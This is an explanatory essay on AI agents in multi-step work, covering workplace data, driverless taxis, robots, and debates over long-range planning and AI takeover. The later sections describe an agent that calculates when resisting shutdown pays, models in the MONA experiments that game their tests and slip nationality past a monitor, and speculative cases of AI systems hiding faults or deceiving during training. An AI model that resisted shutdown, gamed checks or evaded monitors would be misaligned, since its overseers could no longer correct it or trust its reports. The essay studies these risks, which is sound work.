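The order of tasks within a job matters for the same reason. Burnham's *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs* uses teaching as an example. A lecturer prepares material in one block, which AI could do as a chain, while a tutor keeps switching between preparing material and responding to the student.

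The formula probably makes long chains look better than they are. It assumes that a failed attempt does no damage and that a retry is as likely to succeed, whereas METR's agents usually either solved a task every time or failed every time. It also assumes that checking the finished claim takes no longer than checking one step. If the employee has to look up the flight records again to trust the claim, checking it may take much longer. In the easy version of the example, the chain stops saving time once the instruction and final check together take more than about 6.9 minutes.

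### Do workers use AI in chains?

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues used a US government database of about 18,000 tasks in 872 occupations. They combined it with human ratings of which tasks suit AI and with records of which tasks people had used Claude for. The database doesn't include the order in which people do the tasks, so the researchers had GPT-5-mini put them in a plausible order.

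Tasks done with AI appeared next to each other more often than they did when the researchers shuffled the order at random, but the average unbroken run was only 1.45 tasks long. Since every run has at least one task, at least 55% of runs must have contained only one.

The second test examined how scattered the suitable tasks are. Demirer and colleagues calculated an index by merging neighbouring tasks that suit AI and dividing the number of tasks left by the original number. If two of an occupation's five tasks merge, its index is 4/5, or 0.8. Among occupations with the same share of tasks that AI could speed up without additional software, the share of tasks performed by AI was 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points lower for each 0.1 increase in the index. That result used a broad definition of suitable tasks to calculate the index. With a narrow definition, the index had no statistically significant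 effect.

The third test compared similar tasks that appear in different occupations. A task was about 4 or 5 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if the task just before or after it was too. Whether tasks two places away were done with AI made no clear difference.

These patterns fit the model, but Demirer and colleagues don't claim that they prove cause and effect. The data also can't show whether the AI passed its output from one task to the next. An analyst who asks Claude to clean some data, checks the result, then asks for a chart and checks that too still appears in the data as a run of two AI tasks. The results are better evidence that AI use clusters in certain parts of a job than that workers are already skipping checks.

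### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis drive without a person approving each step, and a wrong step can kill someone. Their software has traditionally had three parts. *Perception* uses cameras and other sensors to identify what is around the car. *Prediction* estimates where other road users will go. *Planning* chooses the car's own path and speed.

Suppose a self-driving car is behind a cyclist who is approaching a parked van. The car's perception software locates both, its prediction software estimates the chance that the cyclist will swing out to pass the van, and its planning software decides whether to slow down or overtake. Identifying the cyclist in one image is a single-step task within the multi-step task of driving. Some newer systems use one network trained to do several of these jobs, so the parts are not always separate.

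Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. In an earlier update, Waymo said its cars were driving over 4 million miles a week. Anyone can order a car with an app in more than ten cities.

Waymo estimates, from an analysis of five of those areas, that its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury than human drivers would have been, and in 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. It puts the difference in injury crashes at 841, which, combined with the 82% figure, implies that its cars had about 185 and human drivers would have had about 1,026.

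These are the company's figures about its own product, but they are broadly consistent with an outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police, and in 81% fewer injury crashes. Results ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco, except in Austin, where the crash rate was 4% higher than for human drivers but the sample was small.

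The comparison required a lot of judgement because companies have had to report even trivial scrapes, while about half of all crashes with human drivers go unreported. The researchers read the reports and estimated which crashes an ordinary driver would have told the police about. They put only 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on in that group. Waymo was the only company that published its driverless mileage, so IIHS couldn't calculate a crash rate for the other companies.

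The study counted 64 such crashes in driverless operation, or about one every 780,000 miles. If the cars average 15 miles an hour and revise their plan once a second (both invented figures), they make about 190 million revisions per crash. The car can correct most small errors a moment later, so the software doesn't have to get every revision right. A driverless car plans only a short way ahead when it steers, and a separate map search finds the route across the city.

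People still help the cars. Waymo has described remote staff who give a car information, such as which lane is open beside a building site, while the software keeps control of the driving. Crash rates are a better measure of safety than of independence, because they don't show how often the cars request help or stop before finishing a trip.

Waymo also extends its cars' permissions in stages. In July 2026 it was driving a new vehicle model with a specialist on board and was about to remove the specialists from its cars in four more cities, where only employees would ride at first. In Dallas and Houston, it began serving people from a waiting list in February and opened the service to everyone in August, though it had not yet added freeways in Dallas. On the usual scale of driving automation, these cars are at Level 4, which means they need no human supervision under certain conditions. No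 car has reached Level 5, which would remove those conditions.

### Robots in unfamiliar rooms

Robots that handle objects are harder to assess. Factories have used robot arms for decades, mostly to repeat movements that engineers programmed, so people have done most of the planning, as in the fixed workflows above. But a robot tidying a kitchen it has never seen has to find the objects, decide what to do with them, and notice when it has dropped one.

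Research robots have attempted such jobs. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that robots running its π0.5 model had cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. This was a trial, and in a trial researchers can choose the tasks, stay close to the robot and put everything back between attempts. A customer would want to know how often someone had to help the robot and whether a remote operator controlled it for part of the job.

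Success rates from different trials are hard to combine because laboratories use different rooms, tasks and rules for partial credit. Partial credit can raise a score a lot, as it did in the terminal benchmark. A robot that puts away each of ten dishes with 95% reliability will clear the whole table only about 60% of the time. Without a shared test, no single percentage can summarize how well robots do long jobs in unfamiliar homes. Their record also can't be compared with Waymo's, which comes from millions of miles of paid and public use.

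### Why do companies permit less than agents can do?

How much multi-step work a deployed system does depends partly on what its errors cost. Suppose the rebooking agent buys the wrong ticket in 2% of cases, and each mistake costs €300. Without checks, the average loss is €6 per booking. If the agency pays an employee €2 to check each booking, and the employee catches 90% of the mistakes, the average cost falls to €2.60, including the check. The check saves money until the agent's error rate falls below about 0.7%. If the same agent writes summaries for colleagues, with the same error rate but a cost of only €5 per mistake, the average loss is ten cents, so a €2 check would cost more than it saves.

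To make that choice, the agency needs the agent's error rate on its own bookings, which a 50% time horizon can't supply.

Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If every action had the same independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about 55% of runs with a hundred actions would contain at least one irreversible action. They are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, though, which would let a company ask for approval there without interrupting other agents.

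Expensive checks can keep an agent from being used at all. If checking a booking costs €10 because the employee has to repeat the whole search, the agency is better off skipping the check and accepting the €6 loss. But if she can make the booking herself for €5, the agency has no reason to use the agent. Software is unusually easy to check because people can run it, which may help explain why it accounts for nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample. In medicine or law, checking may take as much expertise as doing the work. The insurance-approval agent that Pan and colleagues describe gets its real feedback only later, through financial losses or delays for patients.

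Liability is another reason to keep a person involved. When an employee approves a payment, it is fairly clear who made the decision. A driverless taxi has no driver to hold responsible, and Waymo is working with the insurer Allianz Partners on claims and insurance before its planned services in London and Munich. The developers in the survey seemed more worried about whether their agents work. Technical performance, which includes reliability, was the main priority for 38% of them, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance.

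An agent also needs access. When Claude Code stopped by itself, it was asking for missing passwords, tokens or permissions in 12% of cases. Companies often withhold such access. In one of the case studies, an agent investigates faults in running software. It can read the company's systems but can't change them, so it writes a report for an engineer. A better model would presumably write better reports, but the engineer would still have to make the repair.

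## How much does long-range planning help in an unpredictable world?

If companies gave agents wider permissions and fewer checks, planning further ahead would help the agents only as far as they could foresee the results. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing 3-dimensional chess* (2022) that agents couldn't foresee results very far ahead. They expect AI to surpass people at writing software, visual design and parts of science, but to have a much smaller advantage in long-term strategy.

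### Engineers and chief executives

Barak and Edelman call a goal *short-term* if people can judge the result on its own merits, as with a bridge design or a program that meets a specification. A *long-term* goal, such as maximising a company's value over ten years, needs a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence before trying it. This differs from the distinction between single-step and multi-step tasks, since they count driving across a city as short-term even though it takes many dependent actions.

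They are arguing against a scenario in which an AI with long-term goals of its own takes control away from people. Their argument rests on these premises:

- People will have strong short-term AI systems too. A hostile AI would therefore have to beat people who use such tools, not people as they are today.
- In a complex world, uncertainty grows with the horizon until the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. Extra intelligence helps less and less beyond that point.
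- Short-term systems can supply most of AI's benefits, partly because their work is easier to grade and so to train. If someone builds a powerful long-term system, it may also be possible to extract its useful skills as short-term tools.
- Training on short-term objectives won't consistently produce long-term goals unless those goals are correlated with the objectives.

If all this is right, a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers could compete with one run entirely by AI.

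Barak and Edelman cite cognitive tests from the Swedish army as evidence that strategy depends less on intelligence. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, chief executives of large companies 0.85, and members of parliament 0.7. But companies choose executives for several traits at once, which lowers the average for any one trait, even a very valuable one. Average scores also rise with company size, from 0.4 for the heads of the smallest companies to 0.85 for those of the largest. And the tests cover only humans, so we can't tell from them what far greater intelligence would add.

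### What does a better measurement buy?

The limit on prediction has a simple mathematical form. Suppose a forecast starts with an error ε₀, which grows as ε₀e^(λt), and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches Δ. The forecast then lasts for a time

T = ln(Δ/ε₀)/λ

Each tenfold reduction in the initial error adds the same amount to this time, ln(10)/λ, or about 2.3/λ.

Heninger (2023) applies this idea to pinball. Each time the ball hits a disk on the table, the uncertainty in its position grows about fivefold, so λ is ln 5 per bounce. An initial uncertainty the size of an atom grows to the size of a disk after 12 bounces. By the formula, an initial uncertainty of a thousandth of a millimetre would allow about six bounces, so measuring ten thousand times more accurately only doubles the length of the forecast.

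Useful forecasts of day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes extend about ten days ahead. *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020) defends an estimate that a tenfold reduction in the initial uncertainty, with a nearly perfect model, would add at most five days. In the formula, a gain of five days means that λ is about 0.46 per day and errors double every day and a half. Two other researchers had questioned the method behind the estimate, so the figure isn't settled. The formula may also overstate how far ahead forecasts can reach, because it allows a forecast of any length if the measurements are good enough, while the atmosphere may have a limit that better measurements can't extend.

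Some features of a chaotic system remain predictable. A day in Oslo next January will almost certainly be colder than one in July, even though nobody can forecast that day's temperature now. In the discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that the world contains processes on many timescales, and that a planner can start from the slow ones. She also noted that wealth and technology have kept growing for a long time instead of settling into random fluctuation. Barak replied that relatively simple rules already capture most of what is predictable over long periods. That may be true of economic growth, but neither Kosoy nor Barak measured how much a better forecaster could add.

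### Planning without a long forecast

Heninger concludes that unpredictability limits how well someone can play pinball. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* objects that good players don't need to predict the twelfth bounce. They catch the ball with a flipper, aim for a ramp that returns it to them, and keep it away from the disks. Another commenter reports that professionals can keep a ball in play for days. Heninger had described the same strategy, so the two sides mostly agree about how people play but disagree about whether a limit on prediction implies a useful limit on performance.

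Several methods let an agent act well without a long forecast:

- *Replanning.* If the agent measures the ball's position to within a millimetre after every bounce, the uncertainty reaches only about five millimetres before the next measurement, however long the game lasts.
- *Keeping options open.* Suppose a passenger's meeting may move to another day. A fixed ticket costs €100 and she would need a second one if the meeting moved, while a flexible ticket costs €120. The flexible ticket is cheaper on average whenever the chance of a move is above 20%, so the agent doesn't have to predict what will happen.
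- *Gathering information.* A phone call about the bridge was the delivery van's best first action for this reason.
- *Making the environment more predictable.* A hotel beside the airport removes the risk of a late train in the morning. In physics, rapid vibration of its pivot can keep an upside-down pendulum upright, with no forecast of how it would otherwise fall.

All of these can still require planning. The flexible ticket, for example, is useful only if the agent buys it before the meeting moves. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* similarly argues that a good planner, asked to solve a problem, would look for plans that don't depend on unpredictable events.

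Another claim in the pinball reply is that the speed of control, the quality of prediction and the power of intervention can substitute for one another. A controller that reacts within a millisecond needs only a crude forecast, whereas a government that changes its pension system may wait decades for the result and can't rerun the experiment. Barak and Edelman's argument is therefore most convincing where feedback is slow and interventions are weak.

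*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the argument from chaos would also rule out successful planning by people. To avoid this, defenders of the argument would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth knowing. That is a fair demand, but the claim that many useful regularities remain undiscovered also needs evidence.

### Long-term aims, short-term skills

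An agent may not need to plan better than people over long periods to achieve a long-term goal. One commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay argues that such an agent would choose simple plans that use its advantages, such as superior engineering skill. If it gained money, computers or access to important systems early, it could decide later how to use them. So diminishing returns to long-range planning wouldn't by themselves prevent a loss of control.

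Barak answers that defenders will also have strong AI tools, so the balance between attack and defence need not shift. Kosoy doubts that people can easily tell a short-term system what to defend, since "prevent hacking" is hard to specify completely. This part of the dispute depends less on chaos than on whether defenders get good tools in time and use them.

Another commenter described how a company might create long-term goals by accident. Suppose it trains a coding system on how well its software seems to perform in use. Some versions hide faults because doing so improves the measured result. The company discovers this months later and adds the cases to the training data. The system may learn not to hide faults, or it may learn to care about what people will discover later, which is a longer-term goal than the company intended. The commenter roughly guessed a 40% chance of a significant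 problem of this kind if developers kept using similar techniques.

The same commenter gave a 25% chance that deception would soon become a serious problem that resists simple fixes. A system that already had a long-term goal could do well in training to keep training from changing that goal. Its behaviour would look the same as that of a system whose only goal was the short-term task.

Edelman responded that businesses have good reasons to prevent tampering, because they would suffer much of the harm. He added that deception would have to occur very consistently to refute the claim that powerful short-term systems are possible. But, as the commenter replied, even occasional deception would be dangerous if developers couldn't tell which systems were deceptive. Both percentages are one critic's personal guesses from 2022, not measurements of how often these possibilities occur.

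### Would a system that only predicts fall behind?

The essayist Gwern takes the opposite side to Barak and Edelman in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A *tool AI* supplies information and leaves the actions to people, as a navigation app does for a driver, while an *agent AI* acts by itself. Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tools economically because people want to reach their destination, not to receive directions, and because waiting for human approval limits how much time a faster AI can save.

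How much human involvement slows an AI system depends on how often the person intervenes. An AI trader in a fast financial market would be useless if a person had to approve every trade. A chief executive who makes a few large decisions a month slows her AI engineers much less.

Gwern also argues that choosing actions improves learning and inference. Suppose one of 1,024 successive versions of a program introduced a fault. A system that must choose all its tests in advance needs 1,023 to be sure of finding that version. A system that chooses each test after seeing the last result needs only ten, because it can start in the middle and halve the possibilities each time. Similarly, medical trials that stop once the answer is clear need fewer patients and less money.

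A tool AI could get the same benefit by telling a programmer which version to test next, though the programmer would have to run ten tests. Many other choices that Gwern counts as actions, such as which part of an input to focus on or how long to compute, happen inside the system or during its training. A developer can allow these without letting the system send an email or spend money. So although a predictor benefits from making choices, only some of those choices require access to the outside world.

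Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because it can choose not to act. The proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and it assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. A real agent may learn the wrong lesson, and its mistakes can do more harm than a tool's.

### Evidence from forecasts, games and companies

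Forecasting supports a version of Barak and Edelman's claim. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's advice to concentrate on questions of intermediate difficulty, where effort helps most, because simple rules are enough for easy questions and nobody does well on the hardest ones. But the weather estimate suggests that this intermediate range can move further into the future as forecasters improve, so we can't infer from his advice how far ahead AI will be able to plan usefully.

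Chess gives less support to the idea that people with tools will keep up. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of people and chess programs regularly beat programs alone. Gwern reports that from about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided such games. Barak and Edelman acknowledge that no major tournament of this kind seems to have been held since AlphaZero, presumably because the human partners would add nothing. However, chess has fixed rules and no hidden information, so long calculation helps much more in chess than in a market. The benefit of search also seems to vary between games, since extra search helped MuZero much more in Go than in Atari.

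The itinerary tests by Zhou and colleagues more closely resemble a changing world. Their agents did much worse when they had to discover changes than when the simulator reported them, so better monitoring would probably have helped more than forecasting further ahead.

Business simulations could test both positions more directly, because researchers can repeat the same year under the same conditions. A high profit wouldn't prove long-range planning, since an agent might earn it by keeping accurate stock records and planning no more than a week ahead. A better test would compare the same model with short and long planning horizons while varying how unpredictable the simulated market is.

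### Agents that plan around their operators

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues focus mainly on agents that plan over long periods far more effectively than people. If such an agent aims to maximise its reward, and people may withhold that reward, it has an incentive to remove their control over it. The paper argues that the incentive to deceive people and resist control applies to long-term planning agents generally, not only to those trained by reinforcement learning.

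A simple example shows why the planning horizon matters. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 a day, and its operators will switch it off after 100 days. If it tries to stop them, it has a 10% chance of earning the reward forever and a 90% chance of being shut down immediately.

| Discount rate per day | Value of cooperating | Value of resisting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 63 | 10 |
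| 0.9999 | 99.5 | 1,000 |

Resisting becomes the better choice once γ exceeds about 0.999. To make that choice, the agent needs only a reasonable estimate of its chance of success, not a detailed forecast of the distant future. If better security cut that chance to 0.1%, resisting would be worth only 10 even in the last row. This supports Barak and Edelman's suggestion that developers use short-term AI to strengthen defences.

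Testing may not reveal whether an AI would escape control. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, asks how anyone could find out without giving the AI an opportunity to escape. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that governments prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

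Such a rule needs a way to identify those agents. *Position* (2025) argues for regulation based on the sequences of actions that agents take autonomously. Counting steps would be a poor way to identify the agents, since one booking command can have the same effect as thirty clicks, and a short sequence can do more damage than a long one.

### Short-horizon training and its price

Another approach is to let agents carry out long tasks but train them to optimise only one step at a time. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine this with an overseer who judges in advance how useful each action will be later. The training reward for an action is

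r = r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval. Later rewards don't affect the training of earlier actions, so the agent gains nothing from preparing a trick that will pay off several steps later. It can still learn to work towards a distant goal if the overseer approves of the steps.

One of the experiments closely resembles a case Barak and Edelman had discussed, in which a coding system writes the tests for its own later work. They argued that the system would have no reason to write a bad test now to make a later reward easier to get, because training would reward each task separately. Farquhar and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash write tests and then a program to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, which passes later rewards back to earlier steps, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests. Its programs passed those tests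 but did badly on hidden ones. With MONA, the model got a lower training score but did better on the hidden tests. Barak and Edelman's reasoning held for short-horizon training, but it doesn't cover agents that developers train on whole runs.

In another experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide based on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that using nationality would improve the score. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, and a monitor failed to detect this. With MONA, the model didn't learn to do this, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

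The overseer has to judge an action before seeing its consequences. The hidden signals returned when the researchers based approval on the loan decisions that a fixed copy of the model later made. The method still allows cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that just contains the expected answers. It also doesn't remove goals that a model has acquired elsewhere, so it doesn't fully address the concern about deception.

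One drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. In a 2016 Go match, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move that top players first thought was a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably have rejected it. If Barak and Edelman are right about strategy, this drawback would be serious in Go but minor in running a company, where plans too complex for people to understand would rarely help.

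An agent trained on short horizons also learns less from results. A programmer learns more by running code than by reading it, and an overseer who judges actions before seeing their results is likely to judge worst in unpredictable settings, where trying things is most informative. Short-horizon training could therefore be a serious disadvantage even where long-range planning has little value.

Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of January 2025 because they thought those systems posed limited risks. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had carried out unauthorised multi-step actions against outside organisations. MONA's language-model experiments had only two steps per task, so they can't show whether shorter training horizons would have prevented such actions.
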